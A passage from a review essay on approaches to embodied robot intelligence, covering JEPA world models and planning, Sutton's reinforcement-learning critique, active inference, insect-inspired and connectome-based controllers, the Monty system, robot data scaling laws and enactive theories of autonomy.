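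The same freedom creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder gives every clip the same vector, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the vectors contain no information. Assran and colleagues prevent this by never adjusting the second encoder to reduce the loss. Instead, its weights are a slow average of the first encoder's past weights. After each training step, each weight might keep 99.9% of its old value and take 0.1% from the first encoder. The two encoders then cannot easily end up producing the same constant output.

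This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that there is only a limited theoretical understanding of why. They use a single encoder and add a penalty to the prediction loss. The penalty projects the encoder's vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would put all the values along a direction at one point, so the penalty would be large. Their model has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics card. In simulated tasks it was competitive with a system built on a large pretrained vision model, and it planned up to 48 times faster.

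### Planning by searching over actions

A model trained to fill gaps in video has not learned specifically what a robot's movements do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered. Each action consists of seven numbers for the gripper, much like RT-X's. The predictor takes the current frame, the arm's state and an action, and outputs the encoder's vectors for the frame a quarter of a second later. The recordings had no task labels and included failed attempts. A world model can learn from these failures how a cup slips, for example, whereas a robot that learns by imitation would copy them.

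To give the robot a job, a person supplies a picture of the finished state. The encoder converts the picture into goal vectors z_g, and the program looks for the actions a₁ … a_T whose predicted result comes closest:

minimise ‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the arm's current state and z the vectors of the current view. The search, known as the cross-entropy method, starts with 800 random candidates. It keeps the ones that end nearest the goal, draws 800 new candidates around them and repeats this ten times. If the goal picture shows the gripper further to the right, the first candidates scatter in all directions, the best of them lean right, and the next round scatters around that lean. The robot carries out one action, takes a new picture and starts the search again.

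The team tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a 2024 vision-language-action model that the team had trained further on the same collection of robot data, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials on the two pick-and-place tasks. When the team ran the search with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating model, it needed four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place, which supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels for control.

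These results have limits that the percentages don't show. For pick-and-place, a person gave the robot two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, which divided the job into steps. This probably explains why the robot did better at pick-and-place than at grasping. The team also tried several camera positions before settling on one that worked. Each action took 16 seconds to compute, and the arm stood still meanwhile, much like Moravec's cart.

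### Larger models and longer plans

Researchers have since worked on all three weaknesses. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) applied the prediction loss to the visible blocks as well as the hidden ones, which gave the encoder a much better record of depth. The robot grasped a cup in eight trials out of ten, up from six, but its success rate at placing the cup stayed at eight out of ten. With so few trials, the improvement in grasping could be luck. Most of the remaining failures came from closing the gripper too early or loosening it on the way.

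Scale made a clearer difference. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 robot platforms. They found that the prediction error L depends on the total training computation C in a regular way:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is an error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models of up to two billion weights closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones. In simulation, abilities appeared in a fixed order as computation grew. The arm could first move to a target, then move while holding something, then go around an obstacle, and finally push an object towards a goal, which took about a hundred times the initial computation.

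In tests on a real robot arm, the team gave each model one picture of the final state and no intermediate pictures. They also ran two vision-language-action models from Physical Intelligence for context.

| Model | How the goal is given | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

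Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as a contest, because the two kinds of model received different goals and different training. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data. Giving the goal as a picture avoids that problem, but someone has to produce the picture, which is awkward for a request such as "tidy up". The largest models were also close to the error floor E, so the researchers expect further progress to require more varied robot data, not just larger networks.

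Long tasks remain the hardest because prediction errors add up over many steps and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In *H-JEPA*, a paper from LeCun's new company and several universities, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several world models, each predicting in steps twice as long as the model below. The top model makes a rough plan to reach the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the target for the next model down, and so on until the lowest model outputs movements. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and took less computation. The upper levels kept the robot's position and dropped the pose of its legs, although nobody had programmed them to.

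That division of labour depended on the legs moving much faster than the body as a whole. In simulated tasks with blocks and cubes, where everything moves at a similar pace, the upper levels left out little, and on one task a third level made planning much worse. Zhang and colleagues used real robot recordings only for offline tests, so the benefit has not yet been shown on a physical robot.

The search takes a lot of computation, since each level of H-JEPA refines between 25 and 800 candidate sequences over dozens of steps. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces this refinement with a network that proposes, in a single pass, sequences close to behaviour in the training data, and uses the world model only to pick the best. This brings the method closer to a vision-language-action model.

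LeCun's approach still uses transformers, which serve as the encoders and predictors in V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA. Backpropagation sets their weights, which stay fixed while the robot works. On the ladder from adding to rebuilding, these systems change the training signal but keep the network and the learning rule. V-JEPA 2 even follows the additive order, learning passively from the internet first and getting a body afterwards. Its 62 hours of robot data amount to less than 0.01% of its million hours of video, and they never change how the encoder represents a scene. People steered the arm during those hours, so the robot is still comparable to Held and Hein's kitten in the carriage.

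The evidence supports LeCun's view that predicting in an abstract space is a good way to learn from video, and that a robot can plan with the resulting model after training on little robot data. His larger claim, that language models are a dead end, has become harder to defend. General-purpose language models lead Playground's robot ranking, and Google DeepMind's robots can tie bows, a harder task than the cup-lifting that JEPA robots mostly do. Money and effort explain some of that difference, but nobody has shown a physical task that a JEPA robot can learn and a robot built on a language model cannot.

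### Learning from reward

Sutton objects that language models have no goals. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next. Because it has no goal in the world, nothing makes its answers good or bad, and it can't learn from what follows them. He said that a young squirrel learns to live in trees without anyone showing it the correct movements. On this view, LeCun's passive video has the same fault as text, because the learner doesn't choose what it watches.

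Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. One of its basic methods, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward to expect from each state s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose a robot holds a cup above a shelf, and the estimated value V of that state is 0.5. The cup slips, the reward is zero, and the new state has a value of 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0 + 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.41, and the old state's value falls to 0.459. The system has learned that its grip was worse than it had estimated, without being shown a correct one.

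The best evidence that learning by trial and error can surpass human examples comes from board games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, which had started from human games. But its successor AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, and a robot making one attempt a minute would need about 84 years to make that many. A robot learning to tidy a kitchen would also have no equivalent of Go's rule for deciding who has won.

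World models can reduce the number of attempts a robot needs. In 2022, researchers at Berkeley ran a system called DayDreamer on a four-legged robot. The robot learned a world model from its own movements and practised using the model's predictions. Within about an hour, it could roll off its back, stand up and walk. This is closer to how the kitten that walked learned than anything V-JEPA 2 has done, though walking in a laboratory has a simple reward.

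Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has already made language models very strong at mathematics. Sutton could claim this as support for learning from reward, but it is also evidence against his view that text is the wrong place to start, since imitating people is what got these systems to the point where rewards could teach them something. He also wants systems to keep learning from reward after release, for as long as they run. In 2024 he and his colleagues showed that networks trained by ordinary backpropagation gradually lose the ability to learn new things, so his proposal changes the learning rule as well as the training signal. It has no particular requirements for the body.

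### The bitter lesson

Sutton's well-known 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", challenges any proposal to rebuild the architecture. Looking back over seventy years of AI research, he found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped for a while, but then a general method that could use more computation overtook their systems. He singled out two such methods, search and learning. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write into a machine by hand, and that engineers should build in only the methods a machine can use to find those contents for itself.

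Many engineers read the essay as a defence of scaling up language models, because a transformer has little built-in knowledge of grammar or physics and improves with computation. Sutton only partly agrees. A language model uses a general method, but it learns from a vast amount of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake it, just as game-playing systems trained by self-play overtook those trained on human games.

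The essay also counts against copying the brain. An engineer who wires a network like an animal's cortex, or designs a body around opposed muscles, is building in what biologists know, and if the historical pattern holds, a simpler system with more computation will do better. Sutton avoids contradicting himself because he takes only the squirrel's situation as his model, that of an animal with goals that learns from consequences, and leaves its anatomy aside. But an animal's situation can't be entirely separated from what it inherits. A foal stands within an hour or so of birth, so much of its skill is inborn. Evolution also gave animals their rewards, such as the taste of sugar, whereas a person has to choose a robot's. Someone who favors rebuilding the architecture can add that evolution was a search that used a huge amount of computation, and that copying its results reuses that computation.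 Sutton's cases cannot rule this out, because in all of them the knowledge that lost came from human experts.

### Acting to make predictions come true

LeCun's systems use prediction to plan, while Sutton's learn from reward. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the mid-2000s on, accounts for both with one quantity. In this theory, an organism has a model that predicts what it will sense. When the prediction doesn't match what it senses, the organism can revise its belief about the world or act to make the world fit the prediction.

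A simplified version for one joint shows how. Let o be the elbow angle that the senses report, μ the angle the agent believes, and p the angle its model predicts, which here is the angle for reaching a cup. Each kind of disagreement has a weight, and the agent minimises

F = ½[w_o(o − μ)² + w_p(μ − p)²]

Friston calls F free energy, and its full form covers any probabilistic model. Suppose the elbow is at 10 degrees, the prediction is 30 degrees, w_o is 1 and w_p is 3. F is then lowest when the belief is 25 degrees, where it equals 150. If the arm moves to 30 degrees, the belief also becomes 30 degrees and F falls to zero. The prediction has worked as a motor command, and the agent needed no separate reward.

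Critics of active inference ask why an agent that avoids surprise would not sit in a dark, silent room forever. Supporters answer that an animal's model includes the prediction that it will be fed and warm, so the dark room soon becomes very surprising. This answer leaves much of the explanation to predictions the animal was born with. Supporters also have the agent prefer actions that reduce its uncertainty, such as opening a cupboard to find out what is inside. The JEPA planners lack this preference because they score an action only by how close it brings the scene to the goal picture. Researchers have tested active inference mainly on small problems, and it has no robot results to match those of RoboJEPA or π0.5.

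Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, based a programme for embodied AI on Friston's principle but kept a role for language models. They argue that these models invent facts because they don't care about the truth, and they expect such care only from an agent that has to maintain its own existence in a world it acts on. A pretrained model could still serve as one component, just as a newborn has some abilities from the start. Their idea of a world is broad enough that an internet router that adapts to its traffic counts as embodied.

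### World models before words

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, object to that order. Vision-language-action models start from language, but in people, as in evolution, a model of the world develops first, through moving and sensing, and language is connected to it later. A child breaks things before learning the word "fragile". Pezzulo and colleagues think a robot that acquired its world model this way would have no grounding problem to solve later.

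They support this with five kinds of neural circuit. Cells in and near the hippocampus track an animal's place as it moves, and in rats that change the pitch of a tone with a lever, some of the same cells track the pitch. Other circuits represent objects by what the animal could do with them, so a branch is climbable for a monkey but not for a cow. A third group raises alertness and learning speed when there is something to find out. A fourth regulates the body and predicts needs such as hunger before they arise, which provides a sense of good and bad that no engineer has to define. Finally, when an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the command to its sensory areas, which can then cancel the sensations the movement causes.

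The examples show that animals learn in this order, but not that machines must. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which of these features are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and that passive and active learning may produce similar models of some domains, such as space. They also concede that neurobiology does not yet give engineers a method precise enough to build from, whereas the recipe for a vision-language-action model is well defined.

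Their proposal would change the training signal, and it could in principle use transformers that learn from a robot's own exploration before they see any text. But its circuits for hunger and fatigue also require a system with internal states to regulate. Pezzulo and colleagues also stress that brains are active before they have learned much. Grid cells, which map space in a regular pattern, can show that pattern before an animal has explored anywhere, and a worm held still under a microscope runs through the neural patterns of crawling and turning. On their account, experience aligns this activity with the world. A transformer starts from random weights and computes nothing until it receives an input, so giving it that kind of starting point would require changing the network as well as its training.

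## Building on the structure of animal brains

Unlike a neural network that starts from random weights, a honey bee can fly without practice. Its brain already has separate parts for separate jobs before it first leaves the hive. Computer scientist James Marshall of the University of Sheffield and neuroscientist Andrew Barron of Macquarie University in Sydney argued in *Are transformers truly foundational for robotics?* (2025) that engineers should copy such parts. They think transformers give robots only "a facsimile of autonomy".

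According to Marshall and Barron, a transformer matches an input to the output its training makes most likely. It handles new situations by interpolating between its training examples or extrapolating from them, and it becomes less reliable the further a situation is from those examples. They also doubt that such a system can explain itself. If a robot drops a plate and someone asks why, a language model will answer, but its answer is another prediction, with no causal connection to the error. They expect false outputs to persist as long as the method is statistical, so people would have to keep supervising the robots or stay away from them.

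Marshall and Barron's claim that failures of reasoning are inherent in these models has held up poorly. Less than two years after they made it, a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to explain as interpolation between known proofs. Their criticism of how the models handle unfamiliar situations has held up better, since moving a camera was enough to make leading robot-control models fail in 2025. The comparison with the bee does not depend on either point.

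### How a bee does so much with so little

A bee's brain takes up just over a cubic millimetre and has fewer than 960,000 neurons. Nobody has counted its synapses, the connections between neurons, but Marshall and Barron infer from the fruit fly that there are fewer than half a billion. A large language model such as Llama 3.1 has up to 405 billion weights. A bee can still find its way over several kilometres, pick flowers according to what the colony needs, and tell its hive mates where the food is. Marshall and Barron add, citing a radar study of young bees from 2000, that twenty minutes of structured flight around the hive are enough for a bee to navigate proficiently.

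Marshall and Barron attribute the difference to structure. Before training, a transformer's blocks are all alike, whereas an insect's brain consists of modules that each exploit some regularity in the information they handle. The central complex, for example, keeps track of which way the insect is facing. Its cells behave like a ring, with each cell standing for one compass direction. Neighbouring cells excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so only one patch of the ring stays active. When the insect turns, the patch moves round the ring, and the pattern of polarised light in the sky corrects the patch's position. Because the cells form a circle, as directions do, the insect doesn't have to learn that a full turn brings it back to where it started.

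The insect can use its heading and speed to keep a running sum of its movements. A bee that flies 400 metres north and then 300 metres east is 500 metres from home, which lies about 37 degrees west of south. Neuroscientists have built models of the central complex that compute this sum.

The mushroom bodies, an insect's main centres for learning and memory, resemble a three-layer network with a very wide middle layer. In the fruit fly, about 50 kinds of smell signal fan out to roughly 2,000 cells on each side of the brain, and any one smell activates only a small percentage of those cells. Two similar smells therefore activate mostly different cells. When a reward or a shock follows a smell, a chemical signal changes only the connections of the cells that were just active, so the fly can learn to avoid that smell without disturbing what it knows about others. A step of backpropagation, by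 contrast, typically adjusts every weight in a network.

Marshall and Barron suggest that circuits modelled on those in animal brains should handle perception, representing space and choosing between options, and that a transformer could add abilities such as language on top. LeCun also wants a modular architecture, but he would train each module from data, while Marshall and Barron would find out how the animal's circuit works and rebuild it.

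Their article is an argument and reports no experiments. Marshall is a founder and shareholder of Opteran, a company that develops robot software based on insect brains, and Barron is an unpaid adviser to it. Other researchers have shown that the idea works for navigation on a real machine. In 2024 a team at Delft University of Technology flew a 56-gram drone along routes of up to 100 metres and back. The drone stored a few heavily compressed panoramic pictures, much as ants are thought to do, and needed less than 20 bytes of memory per metre. It could do little besides follow a route home.

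### Monty

The most fully documented attempt to build a general learning system on brain structure comes from the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit led by Jeff Hawkins. Hawkins builds on neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's idea that the mammalian cortex repeats one basic unit, the cortical column, many thousands of times. In Hawkins's theory, each column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how its sensor moves. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) extended the theory to the long-range connections between columns, which they think are organised more loosely than a hierarchy.

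The project's software is called Monty, after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) gives the first measurements of its abilities. Monty consists of learning modules that each stand in for a column. A module receives input from a 64 × 64 pixel patch of a camera image, which covers only a small part of an object. The software uses the patch to work out where the surface is, which way it faces, how it curves and what colour it has.

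To learn a mug, the module sets up an empty three-dimensional coordinate system. As the sensor moves over the mug, the module stores what the sensor finds at each location. Storing each point takes one step and no backpropagation.

To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one consists of an object, a rotation, a location on that object and a score for the evidence. When the sensor moves by v, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

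x_t = x_(t−1) + R⁻¹v

Here x is the location on the stored model and R is the rotation that the hypothesis assumes. If the hypothesis is that the sensor is on a mug lying on its side with its opening to the right, a movement of 3 centimetres to the right is a movement of 3 centimetres up the wall of the stored, upright mug. If the stored mug has a rim there, the score rises when the sensor finds a rim and falls when it finds more smooth wall. A surface that faces the wrong way can also lower a score, but a wrong colour can't, because Leadholm and colleagues wanted Monty to rely on shape as people do. The module settles on an answer once its best hypothesis scores far enough above the others.

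Monty can also choose where to look. If the two best candidates are a mug and a soup can, the module lines up the two stored models and looks for the point on the mug that is furthest from any point on the can:

choose i to maximise min_j ‖x_i − y_j‖

where the x_i are points on the mug and the y_j are points on the can. The answer is a point on the handle, so the sensor goes there next.

Several modules can work together by voting. Suppose one module's sensor is on what may be the rim of a mug and another module's sensor is 6 centimetres to the left. The first module calculates where on the mug the second sensor would then be and sends this to the second module, which raises the score of any hypotheses that match. The modules have to agree on the object's position as well as its name. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer movements, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

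Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects. It had learned each one from 14 angles, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube.

| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Angles seen in learning | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
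| New angles, noise and every surface turned blue | 73.1% | 7° |

They also compared Monty with vision transformers, which classify whole pictures. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly from new angles, and a transformer trained from scratch identified about 30%. Random guessing would get 1.3%. A transformer first trained on 14 million pictures matched Monty at identifying objects but was worse at judging their orientation. Monty's own orientation estimates were still off by 46 degrees on average with only eight views per object.

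The systems differed most clearly when they had to learn the objects one after another. The pretrained transformer lost the earlier objects as it learned new ones, while Monty kept nearly all of them. Monty's learning also took about 528 million times less computation, counting the transformer's pretraining.

That last figure overstates Monty's advantage, because the pretraining covered some 21,000 categories of picture and can serve many other tasks, whereas Monty's computation taught it 77 objects. Monty resists forgetting because it stores each object separately, so learning a new object can't overwrite an old one. The drawback is that the computation needed to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty stored only about 4 million numbers after learning everything, against the transformer's 86 million, and that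 an earlier model of this kind resisted forgetting even with a fixed amount of memory.

The tests were also much easier than working in a kitchen. Each object was rigid and appeared alone, and the program gave Monty the object's name and orientation during learning. Monty can recognise a mug, but it has not been tested on moving objects or on actions that change the world, such as picking the mug up. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a video history, includes later work on objects made of parts, a robot hackathon and ultrasound. For now, Monty is good evidence that built-in geometry can greatly reduce the data needed for geometric tasks. Language models have no comparable built-in advantage, but they cover far more of what people do.

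### Controllers built from wiring diagrams

Some researchers copy a brain's actual connections instead of working from a theory about them. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, turned this map into a controller for a simulated fly. Each neuron in the network holds 32 numbers. At each step it receives the sum of its partners' numbers, weighted by how many synapses connect them and negated for partners that inhibit it. The wiring stays fixed while training adjusts how each neuron responds to its input, how the senses feed into the network, and how the network's output drives the joints. The controller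 first learned to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already control walking and flight, then improved by reinforcement learning.

The team also trained comparison networks without the fly's wiring. One kept each neuron's number of connections but shuffled its partners at random. On a sharp turn, the network with the fly's wiring kept the body an average of 8.3 degrees from the target orientation. The error was 13.6 degrees with the shuffled wiring, 13.9 with a standard network that had more adjustable weights, and 125 with completely random connections. The network with the fly's wiring also learned faster from the same examples. The comparison networks had connections of equal strength, which could have put them at a disadvantage, but the fly's wiring still did better after the team removed its synapse counts.

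This is the best evidence so far that an animal's specific wiring helps a controller learn. But it concerns a fly's brain in a fly's body, which evolved together. The controller was also slower and used more memory than a standard network. Its teacher was a standard network, so the wiring was not necessary for the skill.

A simulated fly that walks reveals little about the brain model controlling it unless that model is compared with another. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to the simulated body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained a separate network to convert the worm's motor signals into forces at the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless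 because all the learning took place in the added network. They think a randomly connected network could replace the worm's, though they did not report testing this.

Their warning applies to some widely shared demonstrations. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (March 2026) describes a simulated fly that walks to food, cleans its antennae and eats while a model of the whole fly brain directs it. However, separate controllers that had learned to imitate real flies did the walking, and the team chose by hand which brain cells would steer them. Eon Systems acknowledges that the model cannot learn and that its work does not prove that structure alone is enough.

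Attempts to use fly circuits in robots are at an early stage. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, controlled a simulated humanoid with a network of 3,609 units labelled after fly neurons. It succeeded in 61 of 63 combinations of terrain, speed and starting direction, while a conventional controller that also received measurements of the ground succeeded in 62. When the researchers erased the network's internal state before every step, the robot fell within 1.3 seconds, so the controller needs memory, but any recurrent network could supply that. Guan and colleagues had no record of how the network's connections were derived from the fly, and they write that they have not shown that biological wiring gives any advantage.

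*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) tests a navigation network based on the fly's wiring in a simulated robot. The network kept working best when the robot lost its vision completely, and it needed roughly a third to a fifth as many calculations per step as two standard image networks. One of those networks worked better when only the left eye failed. The results still need repeating with several training runs and on a physical robot.

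Newer maps include more of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026. In this map, many local circuits control behaviour together, without a central controller. This is consistent with Hoffmann and Patni's call for fast low-level controllers. Helix also has a separate fast network, although its builders trained that network from data.

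### Whether data can replace structure

The alternative to building structure in is to let a network find it. Language models improve with scale in a regular way, and robot researchers have looked for the same pattern. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) measured how a robot-control model called GO-1 improved with the number of demonstrations used in its pretraining. Its average score was 0.28 with no pretraining, 0.47 after 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million, where 1 is perfect. The results fit a power law closely:

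Y = βX^α

Y is the remaining gap to a perfect score, X is the number of demonstrations, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative.

The regularity is encouraging for the additive view because more data reliably helps, but the improvement is slow. Going from 100,000 to a million demonstrations cut the gap to a perfect score from 0.53 to 0.42, or by about a fifth. At that rate, a score of 0.8 would take about 1.5 billion demonstrations, which 10,000 people recording one a minute, eight hours a day, would need about ten months to produce. A score of 0.9 would take them more than 800 years. These figures are a rough extrapolation from one model on one set of tasks, and a better model or better data could shift the whole curve.

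The content of the data matters as much as the amount. Robot recordings are repetitive, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that scaling laws for language models assume less correlated data. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a scaling law designed for limited data predicted its robot model's error well, and that each further pass over the same recordings helped less. According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), recordings of new objects and places often help more than repeated recordings of the same situation. *Physical AI* also covers a study of walking that used about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, in which training on more bodies improved performance on unfamiliar ones more than training on more data from the same bodies did.

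*Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) reports that tasks that can vary in more independent ways need far more data to improve by the same amount. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly scaled for breadth (new objects, rooms and robots) and that precision is a largely separate problem. Inserting a charger, which no model managed in Chen and colleagues' test, needs precision more than breadth.

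Built-in structure is most useful where data is scarce or repetitive. A network that already treats directions as a circle, or objects as rigid shapes, doesn't need examples to learn those facts. Enough data can also produce structure that nobody designed. In an abstract for a 2026 conference at CiNet, a Japanese brain research centre, the computer scientist Katharina Dobs describes image networks that develop separate parts for separate kinds of object, such as faces, by learning to recognise things. If training can produce specialised modules, Marshall and Barron's modules might be a result of learning well and not a requirement for it, although a bee has its modules before it has learned anything.

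### Evolution as a training run

A defender of transformers can answer that evolution trained the bee over hundreds of millions of years. Marshall and Barron accept this and describe evolution as pretraining on the scale of a planet, involving trillions of individuals from tens of millions of species. But they argue that no computer could repeat that process, so engineers should study the brains it produced and copy how they work.

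The number of animals probably overstates how much computation it would take to match evolution's results. Natural selection gets very little information from each animal, roughly how many offspring it left. Backpropagation computes a correction for every weight at each training step, so a training run could need far fewer examples than evolution did. Training on text and video, which record what evolved, educated people know and do, is another way to use evolution's results without repeating its search. These records contain many descriptions and pictures of skilled movement but hardly any data on the forces and muscle signals involved, which is where robots are weakest.

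A genome is also very different from a file of trained weights. The honey bee's genome has roughly 240 million letters, each carrying two bits, for a total of about 60 megabytes. Its brain has 960,000 neurons and half a billion synapses. Listing which neuron each synapse leads to would take about 20 bits per synapse, or 1,250 megabytes. The genome is too small to hold that list, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in 2019 and called the limit a genomic bottleneck.

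This partly supports Marshall and Barron, since a small set of rules is enough to build a brain that works almost from the start. It also suggests that engineers should copy the rules rather than every connection. For instance, the wiring from the smell signals to the fly's mushroom bodies appears to be largely random. The fly inherits a general plan for this wiring, in which many cells each sample a few inputs and few cells respond at once. An engineer could build that plan into an ordinary network without a connectome.

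### Whether the bee is a fair comparison

Marshall and Barron compare the bee's twenty minutes with "the prolonged training needed by transformers", but the two figures measure different things. In those twenty minutes, a bee that can already fly, see and keep track of direction learns the surroundings of one hive. The matching figure for a robot is the time it needs to cope with a new place after its general training. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tidied homes it had never been in with no extra training, although not reliably. The smallest Gemini Robotics 2 model adapted to a new body in a few hours. On this measure the bee is probably still ahead, but by far less than a comparison with months of pretraining suggests.

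Bees and AI systems also differ in what they can do. Bees are more flexible than their size suggests, and researchers have taught bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for a reward. But a bee cannot follow a spoken instruction, fold a towel or learn to work a new machine from its manual. Much of a language model's size goes into abilities that no insect has, and engineers can build small networks for narrow jobs. Guan and colleagues describe a standard humanoid-walking network with three layers of 128 units. In 2023 a system from the University of Zurich beat champion drone pilots using a control network with two layers of 128 units, after about 50 minutes of training in simulation. Both networks are much smaller than a bee's brain and do much less. A fair test of structure would give a structured network and a plain one the same tasks and data, as Jin and colleagues did with their foils.

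The comparison holds up best for energy use. If bee brain tissue uses as much energy per gram as human brain tissue, a bee's brain, which weighs about a milligram, runs on about 15 millionths of a watt. The graphics card that runs π0 can draw about 450 watts. This gap remains after training has finished, and a small flying robot can't carry the card or the battery to power it. Architecture accounts for only part of the gap, because a digital chip spends much of its energy moving numbers between memory and processor, while a synapse stores its strength where it uses it.

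The field that applies findings like these to AI is called NeuroAI. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) set out its programme in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, after a workshop in August 2025. They want robots with layered control, from reflexes that take milliseconds to long-term plans, and chips that compute the way nerve tissue does. They also point out that animals learn over many time scales, from seconds to the millennia of evolution, while a language model has only two, pretraining and use. Some researchers have proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal would have to behave like a real one.

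The programme has had little effect on leading AI systems so far. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to explain at the CiNet conference why neuroscience has not strongly influenced AI despite many people's efforts. This is probably partly because neuroscience offers a long list of features without establishing which ones matter. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that one such feature, a body, is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient, and that it could turn the simulated intelligence of language models into actual intelligence. They argue that every agreed example of general intelligence has a body, but this is weak support because until recently every candidate was an animal. They also want machines to have something like pain and pleasure, so that events can be good or bad for the machine itself.

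## Giving the system a state to maintain

An animal's pain and pleasure depend on the condition of its body. Food is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a full one, and a rat that stops eating dies. Some researchers think robots lack this dependence and that better sensors and motors cannot supply it. In their view, an animal perceives and acts to keep itself alive, so the things around it matter to it as help or danger.

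The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo made this case in 2003 against the kind of robotics Brooks had started. Brooks's robots had a closed sensorimotor loop. Di Paolo agreed that a system needs such a loop to have goals, but denied that it is enough. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned his argument into a programme for building machines. The word "enactive" comes from a school of cognitive science that sees thinking as an extension of staying alive.

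### Where a goal comes from

A thermostat works in a closed loop. It senses the temperature, switches the heating on or off and senses the result. An observer can describe 20 degrees as its goal, but a person chose that number, and the thermostat would work just as well at 10. Froese and Ziemke call such a goal extrinsic, and a goal that arises in the system itself intrinsic. They think the goal stays extrinsic even if the loop is made more complicated. For example, a robot could have two extra inputs labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs would affect what the robot does, but an engineer could rename them without changing anything for the robot, so saying that it wants a drink is only a metaphor. The same objection applies to feeding a battery reading to a transformer as one more token.

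Froese and Ziemke use the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas to explain what is missing. Jonas wrote that a machine exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". A bacterium constantly replaces its own molecules, including those of the membrane that holds it together. If this chemistry stops permanently, the bacterium falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium itself, whereas a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees only for the benefit of the people in it.

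Froese and Ziemke derive two requirements from this. The first, constitutive autonomy, means that a system's own processes produce the system, as the bacterium's chemistry builds the membrane and the membrane keeps the chemicals together. This alone is a crude standard, because every state short of destruction counts as equally good. Di Paolo therefore added the second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether it is drifting towards the limit of what it can survive, and acts before reaching it. For example, an adaptive bacterium swims towards more sugar while it still has some in reserve.

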